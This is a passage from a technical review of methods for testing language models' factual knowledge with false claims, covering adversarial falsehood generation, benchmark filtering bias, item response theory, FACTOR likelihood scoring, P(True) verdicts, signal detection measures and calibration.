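Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each model was tested only on the facts it had accepted. Llama 2 13B answered "Yes" to just 19.1% of the true questions about art, then correctly answered "No" to 87.6% of the hardest false ones. Baichuan2 13B answered "Yes" to 90.2% of the true questions and rejected only 41.4% of the false ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these models favour one answer. If so, much of Llama 2 13B's high score comes from its tendency to answer "No".

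Zhu and colleagues also conclude that knowing a domain better doesn't help a model resist falsehoods in it, because the models accepted true statements most often when they were about people but rejected false ones most often when they were about places. This conclusion seems too strong, given that there were only three domains and some models favoured "Yes" or "No". The falsehoods about places were also further from their subjects on average, but this can't be the whole explanation, since places also scored highest among replacements that weren't near.

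### Searching for falsehoods that work

A tester can generate candidate falsehoods and keep those that pass for true, without deciding in advance what makes a falsehood hard. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* does something close to this to test filters that remove false claims from a model's answers. The generator, gpt-5-nano, receives a question, a reference text, a true claim and two lists of earlier falsehoods, those that worked and those that didn't. It must write a new false claim that answers the question and looks plausible, for example by changing a number or date slightly, without repeating anything on either list.

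The program uses a second prompt to check with gpt-5-nano whether a language model could plausibly make this claim by mistake. If the answer is yes, the program keeps the claim; otherwise it tries again. The search therefore selects claims that gpt-5-nano labels as plausible mistakes, which are not quite the same as claims it would wrongly accept as true.

The filters relied on other models to score the claims. As more of these falsehoods replaced true claims, the share of filtered answers without any false claim fell well below the target. With mathematical claims, it dropped quickly even when only 10% had been replaced. But the experiments vary the number of falsehoods, not how carefully gpt-5-nano chose them, so they don't show how much difficulty the search added.

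A search for believable falsehoods can also find true statements. One of the generator's worked examples changes "Gustave Eiffel designed the Eiffel Tower" to "Stephen Sauvestre designed the Eiffel Tower". Sauvestre was the project's architect and shaped the design, so the "false" claim is at least partly true.

*Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) trains a model to write easy or hard wrong answers on request for fill-in-the-blank questions. GPT-4o rated the answers as matching the requested difficulty and rated few of them as invalid.

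### Bias against the model that chose the items

If a tester keeps only the items that one model gets wrong, that model will do badly on the test, and related models may too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 models on tests of inference and common sense. They trained many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

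Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one inference test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. Models that shared their starting point with the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Human annotators had also disagreed more on the remaining items, so some may have been ambiguous or mislabelled.

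Filtering with several models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Suppose four of the models get a question right and three get it wrong. The question is then dropped only if the eighth model gets it right. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that a model's own vote can lower its score but never raise it. In simulations with past results on MMLU, the penalty for voting was 6.48 percentage points with a panel of eight models and 1.03 with a panel of 64.

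Li also found signs of the bias in the real MMLU-Pro. On the questions it kept from MMLU, five of the panel's models scored 1.68 points lower than comparable outside models, relative to their scores on all the questions. Models from the Llama 2 line held four of the eight votes. When Li added 79 descendants of the panel's models to the comparison, 36 pairs of models clearly swapped places, and the model that fell behind in each pair was a Llama 2 descendant. MMLU-Pro also went through a later review, so the panel may not have caused the whole effect.

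Factual tests use similar filters. The 2,104 factual questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) had all proved difficult for a group of open models. Using a group spreads the penalty over several models, but it may make open models as a whole look worse against proprietary ones than they would on unfiltered questions. Li recommends naming the models used to filter a benchmark, along with their families, and reporting their results separately in any comparison.

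FACTOR's fluency filter has a different purpose but raises the same problem. FACTOR scores models by likelihood, and the filter removes falsehoods to which GPT-2 Small assigns a much lower likelihood than the true completion. This puts GPT-2 Small at a disadvantage, and larger GPT-2 models probably share some of it. The bias matters less when comparing two unrelated modern models.

Having a model write the false claims may distort a test less than having it choose them. In the medical tests, DeepSeek V3 lost 10.1 points on wrong options it had written itself, and the other five models lost 10.3 to 11.6.

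### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is 50%.

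Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2.45, a high value that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports for one of its items. A model with an ability of 0 has a 23% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1 has a 77% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 56%, and the item would hardly distinguish the two models. Low discrimination can indicate ambiguous wording, as *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) notes about school exercises, so it could help identify claims that are labeled false but are actually true.

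On a true/false test, even a model that knows nothing should be right half the time. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) allows for this with a third parameter, $g$, for guessing:

$$P=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With $g=0.5$, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 75% chance of being right.

A program estimates the abilities and item parameters together by searching for the values that make the observed answers most likely. This needs answers from many models, and the results can be unstable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it estimates difficulty by dividing by discrimination, so the estimate becomes unreliable when discrimination is near zero.

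The method also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. Sets of false claims can easily break this assumption. A model that knows where John Lennon died will tend to reject all six of KG-FPQ's false versions of that fact, so they shouldn't count as six independent items.

Published uses of item response theory on factual material mostly involve exam questions, not altered statements. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the MMLU subjects that best separate models include high school government and psychology, while college mathematics and abstract algebra are among the worst. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies the theory to 11 benchmarks and reports a difficulty of −2.15 for a simple factual question and 1.73 for a coding task. It also describes a question with an unusually high guessing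 parameter. The question's content is available online, so models may have recognised it instead of guessing.

### When strong models get nearly everything right

An easy test can't distinguish between strong models because they all score close to 100%, which is called a ceiling effect. In 2024, GPT-4 scored between 92.4% and 99.4% on five of the six kinds of falsehood in KG-FPQ's yes/no questions. Only the closest kind, at 78.3% to 89.1%, left much room for improvement.

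In the two-parameter model of item response theory, an item gives $a^2P(1-P)$ information about a language model's ability, where $P$ is the model's chance of answering correctly and $a$ is how sharply the item discriminates between abilities. This information is greatest when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows this pattern for items from a real benchmark. An item that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating one with a 99% chance. Adding thousands of easy claims to a test therefore does little to distinguish strong models.

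Questions with false premises seem to be harder for models, although the evidence is mixed. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle an older set of such questions and calls for subtler ones. But GPT-5 mini scored between 29.3% and 55.6% on four groups of these questions in *IRB* (2026), which generates false premises by swapping names and other details according to fixed rules. GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 25%.

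Another way to avoid the ceiling is to ask about rarer facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions without answer options, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of only 55.6 out of 100. Rejecting false answers would probably be easier than answering the questions, unless the tester also made the false answers close to the truth. Rare facts are also harder to check. Haas and colleagues built their test from an earlier one by OpenAI partly because some of the earlier test's answers were wrong.

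## Comparing the likelihood of true and false versions

FACTOR, the benchmark of altered sentences by Muhlgay and colleagues, doesn't ask the model any questions. The tester gives the model the opening of a document and computes the probability of the true next sentence and of its three false versions. The model is correct if the true completion $c^+$ has the highest mean log-probability per token:

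$$c^+=\arg\max_{c}\frac{\log p(c\mid t)}{|c|}$$

Here $t$ is the opening, $c$ is any of the four completions, and $|c|$ is its length in tokens. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so $\log p(c\mid t)$ is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. A model that chose at random would score 25%.

### Dividing by length

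Each extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so long completions tend to be less probable than short ones whether or not they are true. Dividing by the number of tokens is meant to correct for this, and it can change the winner. Suppose a text about *The Planets* continues "The composer was", and a model assigns these invented probabilities to the tokens that follow:

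| Completion | Token probabilities | Product | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustav Holst (true) | 0.10, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.094 | −0.79 |
| Elgar | 0.12 | 0.120 | −2.12 |
| Ralph Vaughan Williams | 0.04, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.036 | −1.11 |
| Benjamin Britten | 0.02, 0.80 | 0.016 | −2.07 |

Elgar has the highest total probability, but Holst has the highest average probability per token. The tokens after "Gustav" are nearly certain, which raises the average.

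The same effect can give a false version the higher score. If the name in the source had been just "Holst", with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.99 for its two tokens, its mean log-probability would be −1.16. "Vaughan Williams" would then score higher, at −1.11, although "Holst" is nearly three times as probable.

Something similar happened when Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The model gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012 and "BMW Group" 0.001. After adjustment for length, "BMW Group" was slightly ahead, at 0.114 to 0.110. (The wrong answer "BMW" beat both by a wide margin either way.)

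*Under the Influence* (2026) uses the plain sum because, it argues, division only replaces a bias towards short answers with one that depends on how the model splits words into tokens. It also counts a fact as learned only if the right answer scores highest in three different sentence templates. FACTOR is probably less affected by either bias than a test with short answers, because its four completions share most of their words and usually have similar lengths.

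A tester can also divide by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokens. Another correction, pointwise mutual information or PMI, subtracts how probable the answer is without the question:

$$\log p(a\mid q)-\log p(a)$$

This would help if "Paris" scored higher than "Rome" only because it is a more common word. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared these options on 26 small models at several stages of training. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly distinguishable from chance and ranked the models consistently. Dividing by the number of characters won only 55% of its comparisons. PMI was best at separating the small models from chance, but its scores rose least steadily, and it lost that advantage on three larger models.

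The choice of correction seems to matter little in some settings. When Srey and colleagues ranked English statements by likelihood, dividing by length changed the AUC by less than 0.002. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Both division by length and PMI helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. This is unexpected because division normally favours longer options, and it suggests that the bias in these models doesn't come only from adding up more tokens.

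### FACTOR scores from 2023 to 2026

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. The best scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on experts' answers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the training data also mattered. GPT-NeoX-20B had the best Wikipedia score, slightly ahead of OPT-66B, while the OPT models led on news.

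None of these models had trained on the documents in the test, yet they scored well above chance. They may have learned the facts from other documents or inferred them from the opening. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the opening is especially helpful in news articles, which usually cover a single event.

Retrieved text also raised scores on the Wikipedia set for every GPT-Neo and OPT model that Muhlgay and colleagues tested with it. After every eight tokens, a search program used the last 32 tokens to look for a Wikipedia article and placed what it found in front of the text. The search excluded the test documents.

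Later researchers have mostly used FACTOR to test ways of making models more factual. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report scores for ten open models, including these:

| Model | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5% | 74.0% |
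| Mistral-7B | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 75.6% |

LLaMA-65B, released in early 2023, is well ahead on Wikipedia, but much smaller, later models beat it on news by more than 11 points. The news articles date from October 2021 onwards, so the later models had more opportunity to learn about the events, perhaps from the articles themselves.

Sakai and colleagues then changed how the models compute their probabilities. Their methods build on DoLa, which favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer of the network and the last. With one of these methods, LLaMA-7B's Wikipedia score rose from 58.3% to 62.6%, although its weights stayed the same. LLaMA-65B's score fell slightly, and the score of the small model Gemma 2 2B fell from 52.4% to 40.0%. A FACTOR score therefore depends partly on how the tester computes the probabilities, as well as on what the model learned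 in training.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.8% on Wikipedia and 67.5% on news for Llama 3 8B, which is 6 to 8 points below Sakai and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The models differ slightly, but differences in evaluation software may explain much of the gap. In Li and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B scores only 2.0 points higher than Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia and 2.7 points higher on news, but 8.3 points higher on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer.

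Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested retrievers on FACTOR. Retrievers find relevant documents by comparing numerical summaries of texts, and many are made by training a language model further. The original models typically scored 60–70%, and the retrievers made from them 25–35%. Wu and colleagues conclude that this training erodes factual knowledge. They may be right, but they scored the retrievers by the similarity between the opening and each completion. The four completions are nearly identical, so they will have similar scores even if the retriever's weights still contain the facts.

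Most of these models are from 2023 and 2024, even in papers from 2026. Srey and colleagues tested newer models on simple true and false statements. Their contrastive score reached an AUC of 0.879 in English but only 0.570 in Hindi with Qwen 3.5 4B.

### Why perplexity is not enough

Perplexity uses the same average as FACTOR. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

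so lower is better, and FACTOR in effect picks the completion with the lowest perplexity. But researchers usually compare models by their perplexity on ordinary text, without any false versions to cancel out the effect of style.

Muhlgay and colleagues found that perplexity and FACTOR scores usually agree. However, GPT-J 6B had a better perplexity on Wikipedia than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but a lower FACTOR score (53.5% against 57.7%). Retrieval also improved perplexity more than FACTOR scores, in relative terms.

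Confidence can produce the same kind of disagreement. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its choice the same probability $1-\gamma$. The logarithm of its perplexity is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.70 has a log loss of 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 0.95 has a log loss of 0.64, which is worse, because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A test that counts only which answer ranks first would score the second model higher.

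Averaging can also hide errors. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a Transformer of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long strings of one kind, it copies some other long strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, it may copy a long row of zeros correctly but miss a 1 at the end of another row, which hardly changes the average because the row has thousands of digits.

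Text that models write can also have low perplexity and still be inaccurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to protect the privacy of their training data. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the ordinary models did, but a smaller share of their claims was correct.

### Checking the scores against free writing

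Muhlgay and colleagues also tested whether the likelihoods a model assigns to true and false completions predict what it writes. They chose GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B because the two have similar perplexity but different FACTOR scores. For each model, they took 100 pairs of one true and one false completion in which it had assigned the true one a higher likelihood, and 100 in which it had assigned the false one a higher likelihood. They gave the model the text up to the altered words, such as "After completing his term, he", and had it generate three continuations.

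This produced 1,200 continuations. The researchers discarded 14.5% of the samples because they were badly formatted or the "false" completion didn't contradict the true one. They marked each remaining continuation as true, false or neutral with respect to the altered fact.

| Model | Preferred completion | Neutral | True | False | True among non-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | true | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
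| OPT-66B | false | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | true | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | false | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |

Both models wrote the truth much more often when they had given it the highest likelihood in the comparison. When the groups are weighted by how common they are in FACTOR, OPT-66B was right in 38.8% of the continuations that addressed the fact, and GPT-J in 24.8%. Unlike perplexity, FACTOR therefore ranked these two models correctly.

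The percentages in the last column exclude neutral continuations, which made up more than half of the total. The check covers only facts that appeared in a model's continuations, and these may have differed between the two models. This doesn't seem to explain the difference in their results, since OPT-66B also produced more true continuations as a share of the total (17.7% against 10.0%). But the counts behind these figures are small. If the discarded samples were spread evenly, OPT-66B's 4.6% represents about five true continuations out of 115.

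The evidence that FACTOR ranks models better than perplexity is weaker still, because it comes from one pair of models, GPT-J and OPT-66B. OPT-66B has 11 times as many parameters, so ranking the larger model higher would also have been right.

### Preferring the truth and stating it

Even when OPT-66B gave the true completion the highest likelihood, it wrote something false about the fact slightly more often than something true. The comparison includes only the listed false completions, but when the model writes freely, the truth competes with everything else it could write. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also give a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. Such a model would pass a test that compared Olympia only with Tacoma, Spokane and Yakima. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts from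 Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time.

The number of false versions per fact also affects the score. The weights in Muhlgay and colleagues' check imply that both models preferred the truth in about 80% of individual pairs. If the three comparisons in each question were independent, this would give a score of about 51% ($0.8^3$), close to the 53.5% and 57.7% the models got. The same models would score much higher on a test with one false version per fact, though chance would then be 50%.

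A likelihood comparison can also underestimate a model, because the model may split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose the question is who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and the options are "Samuel Clemens" and "Charles Dickens". A model might give "Mark Twain" 0.90, "Charles Dickens" 0.03 and "Samuel Clemens" 0.02. The model would fail, although it gives the right man 92% of the probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem and proposed a form of PMI to correct for it.

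*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when the probability given to other wordings can't change the result. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, all other wordings together have at most 0.20, and adding all of that to the second option would raise it to only 0.30. This guarantee is useless for whole sentences, because any exact sentence has a tiny probability. But FACTOR's four completions share most of their wording, so alternative phrasings of the shared part should affect them all about equally.

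A model may also give the true version a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the fact. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, mostly to test grammar or ambiguity. The changed words never explained the whole difference in perplexity, and on two grammar tasks they explained at most half. In factual sentences, the words after the change can matter in the same way. A model may give "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, by the Seine" a low probability because the Seine doesn't flow through Rome, even if it hasn't learned where the tower is.

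Finally, a tester needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, ranks the answer options by likelihood for open models but has closed models write their answers, so the two groups' scores come from different tests. Even with access, likelihoods may reveal less about chat-tuned models, the kind people actually use. The AUC of Srey and colleagues' score fell from 0.736 on base models to 0.652 on their chat-tuned versions with chat formatting.

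## True-or-false verdicts and calibration

A likelihood comparison makes a model choose between versions of a claim. A tester can also show the model a single version and ask for a verdict, an explicit answer on whether the claim is true. This works even with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But the model can accept both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", or reject both, so the tester has to separate what the model knows from its general tendency to say "true".

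### Written answers and P(True)

The simplest way to get a verdict is to have the model write one. Free-form replies can be long or hedged, so testers usually require a fixed format, such as a single word or a verdict followed by a confidence between 0 and 1.

A tester who can see a model's next-token probabilities can get a true-or-false verdict without having the model write anything. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models a question with a proposed answer, such as George Washington for the first president of the United States. The prompt then offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They call the probability of the "True" option P(True).

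A model usually gives some probability to other tokens too. Many testers therefore divide the probability of "true", $p_T$, by the total for both answers:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p_T}{p_T+p_F}$$

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.60 over words such as "The" and "Well". The raw value of 0.30 looks like doubt, but dividing it by the combined probability of "true" and "false" gives a normalised value of 0.75. Srey and colleagues compared raw and normalised values on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, and found that normalising raised the mean AUC from 0.591 to 0.694.

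### Discrimination and bias

If a model accepts 52 of 100 true claims and rejects 90 of 100 false ones, it is right 142 times out of 200, an accuracy of 71%. The same model would score 90% on a test made only of the false claims and 52% on one made only of the true claims.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates a model's ability to discriminate from its bias towards one answer. It assumes that each claim produces evidence for its truth, and that the model answers "true" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for true claims and another, equally wide, for false ones. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

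Let $H$ be the share of true claims that the model accepts and $F$ the share of false claims that it accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

In the example, $z(0.52)$ is about 0.05 and $z(0.10)$ about −1.28, so $d'$ is about 1.33 and $c$ about 0.62. The positive criterion means that the model needs unusually strong evidence before it says "true". Moving the threshold changes the scores even if the model discriminates exactly as well as before:

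| Criterion $c$ | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 52% | 90% | 71% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −0.62 | 90% | 52% | 71% |

Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they flag answers. On the altered science answers that Wang and colleagues collected, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were both 67% accurate, but Llama flagged 90% of the altered answers and GPT-4o only 66%. Llama's precision of 62% implies that it also flagged about 55% of the unaltered answers, compared with about a third for GPT-4o.

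The direction of the bias also varies. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true news claims more accurately than false ones, while *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same bias towards "No" in English that Braun found. The second paper calculates a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", then uses the lower figure so that the bias can't raise the score. By this measure, the model in the example would score 52%, and one that always said "false" would score 0.

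*Represented but misread* (2026) found that prompts meant to bias models' judgements mainly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. It therefore treats the criterion as a property of the model and the prompt together.

The assumption that the curves are equally wide is often false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) had three small open models answer factual questions and compared the probabilities they assigned to their right and wrong answers. The widths differed in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). When the widths differ, $d'$ depends partly on where the threshold is. AUC doesn't require equal widths, but it does require a graded score rather than only true-or-false verdicts.

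The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Mistral 7B scored higher than the chat-tuned Llama 3 8B on a version of $d'$ adjusted for unequal widths, 1.97 to 1.39, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But Llama had the higher AUC, 0.773 to 0.713. Mistral's adjusted $d'$ also changed a lot when Cacioli grouped the probabilities differently, so AUC seems more reliable here.

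### GPT-5.2 on claims from syntax articles

Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, tested a model with a strong bias towards answering "false". They took 235 statements from 11 articles on theoretical syntax in the journal *Glossa*. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a contradiction of every statement, with instructions to avoid words such as "no" and "not". The researchers reviewed these and settled on one false version per statement. For example, one original statement was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. The false version replaced "absolutive" with "ergative", a different grammatical case.

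GPT-5.2 then judged the statements one at a time. It rejected 92.3% of the false ones but also 48% of the true ones, so its accuracy was 72.1%. Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested three possible reasons for this difference.

The researchers first tested whether the wording alone reveals the answer by training simple classifiers to label statements as true or false. The best classifier was right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. But there were only 88 statements for training and testing, so this result rules out an obvious clue, though not a subtle one. The researchers had also made negative words equally common in true and false statements, so a classifier couldn't have used those words on their own.

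The next test replaced the contradictions with plain negations, which a program made by inserting words ("intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject"). GPT-5.2's accuracy was 70.2%, so explicit negation didn't make the false statements easier to spot. The difference from 72.1% is about nine verdicts out of 470, and the researchers didn't test whether it was significant.

Giving GPT-5.2 ten statements in a list, with instructions to judge each independently, made it answer "true" much more often. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates.

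| Statements shown | True accepted | False rejected | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly, with rewritten contradictions | 52.0% | 92.3% | 72.1% | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| Singly, with plain negations | 51.5% | 89.0% | 70.2% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| In lists of ten, with rewritten contradictions | 68.5% | 80.9% | 74.7% | 1.36 | 0.20 |

The list raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but only because GPT-5.2 became less biased towards "false". Its $d'$, which measures how well it tells true statements from false ones, fell slightly.

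When GPT-5.2 saw a true statement next to its rewritten contradiction and had to choose the more accurate one, it was right 80.9% of the time if the true statement came first and 78.3% if it came second. Catalán Gris and Gerdes say that pairing inflates performance. But signal detection theory predicts an improvement without any extra knowledge, because a general bias towards "false" affects both statements equally and cancels out. If $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$, the expected share of correct choices is

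$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With a $d'$ of 1.48 this is about 85%, so GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on pairs than its separate verdicts would suggest.

Presenting answers in pairs can also introduce a new bias towards one position. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science answers fell from 67% to 60% when Wang and colleagues showed it the original and altered answers side by side. Its precision and recall in that test are about what they would be if it nearly always picked the same position.

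Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that caution, more than lack of knowledge, explains why GPT-5.2 did so much worse on true statements than on false ones. This is plausible, but caution explains only a small part of its errors overall. With the same $d'$ and no bias, its accuracy would have been about 77%, 5 points higher than it was.

### Calibration

A verdict can come with a probability, either P(True) or a number that the model writes. The model is well calibrated if the probabilities match how often claims are true, so that 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. The table shows an invented model's results on 100 true and 100 false claims:

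| Probability given | True claims | False claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 0 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ claims, a mean probability of $\bar p_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ of true claims, then

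$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|$$

Half of the claims are in groups with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.05. In real tests the probabilities vary continuously, and testers usually sort them into ten groups.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

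The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.155. Lower is better for both measures, but a model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If it gives every claim a probability of 0.5 on a balanced test, its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is a poor 0.25.

Something similar happened with the contrastive likelihood score of Srey and colleagues, which they also convert into a probability. In Hindi it barely separated true statements from false ones, and its Brier score of 0.248 was almost the same as that of always predicting 0.5. Yet its ECE makes it look better calibrated in Hindi (0.060) than in English (0.158).

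In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option and asked about each separately. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. P(True) was poorly calibrated when models judged their own answers without worked examples in the prompt. Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge, so false claims written by a weak generator may make a strong model look better than it is.

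Further training on human feedback made the models look badly miscalibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this on three tests with a temperature of 2.5. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.86. The correction doesn't change how the claims rank by probability, so AUC stays the same.

P(True) did much worse in the 2026 experiment by Srey and colleagues, which covered 24 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its mean ECE was 0.339, or 0.206 after normalising. Its mean Brier score was 0.379, or 0.269 after normalising, and both are worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get. The contrastive likelihood score did better, with an ECE of 0.115 and a Brier score of 0.241, which is slightly better than the constant. These averages include several very small models and languages in which all the methods did badly.

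A model's stated confidence can also be useful even when it isn't calibrated. When Catalán Gris and Gerdes kept only the verdicts that GPT-5.2 gave with a confidence of at least 0.75, its accuracy on the statements and their rewritten contradictions rose from 72.1% to 82.7%.

### Three false claims for every true one

A tester can easily generate several false versions of each statement, but this lowers the base rate, the share of claims that are true. Suppose the tester in the calibration example triples the number of false claims, and the model treats the new ones exactly like the old ones. For instance, it still gives a probability of 0.9 to 45% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, but there are now 300 false claims.

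| Probability given | True claims | False claims | Share true | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 45 | 44% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 105 | 13% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 135 | 4% | 0.04 |

The ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.16, although the model hasn't changed. Its probabilities can't account for three quarters of the claims being false unless the tester supplies that proportion. The tester can correct for the new base rate by converting each probability to odds, dividing by three and converting back. For example, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.75. After this correction, the ECE is about 0.04.

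Srey and colleagues did the same with real statements, varying the share of false ones from 10% to 90%. The ECE of their score rose from about 0.1 on a balanced set to 0.4 on the most unbalanced, and fell to as little as 0.04 once they corrected for the base rate. AUC didn't change. Telling the model the base rate in the prompt seems less reliable than correcting the scores afterwards. In *Represented but misread*, models that had only been pretrained adjusted too little for the base rate, and the further trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted too much. Changing the wording roughly halved Gemma's adjustment.

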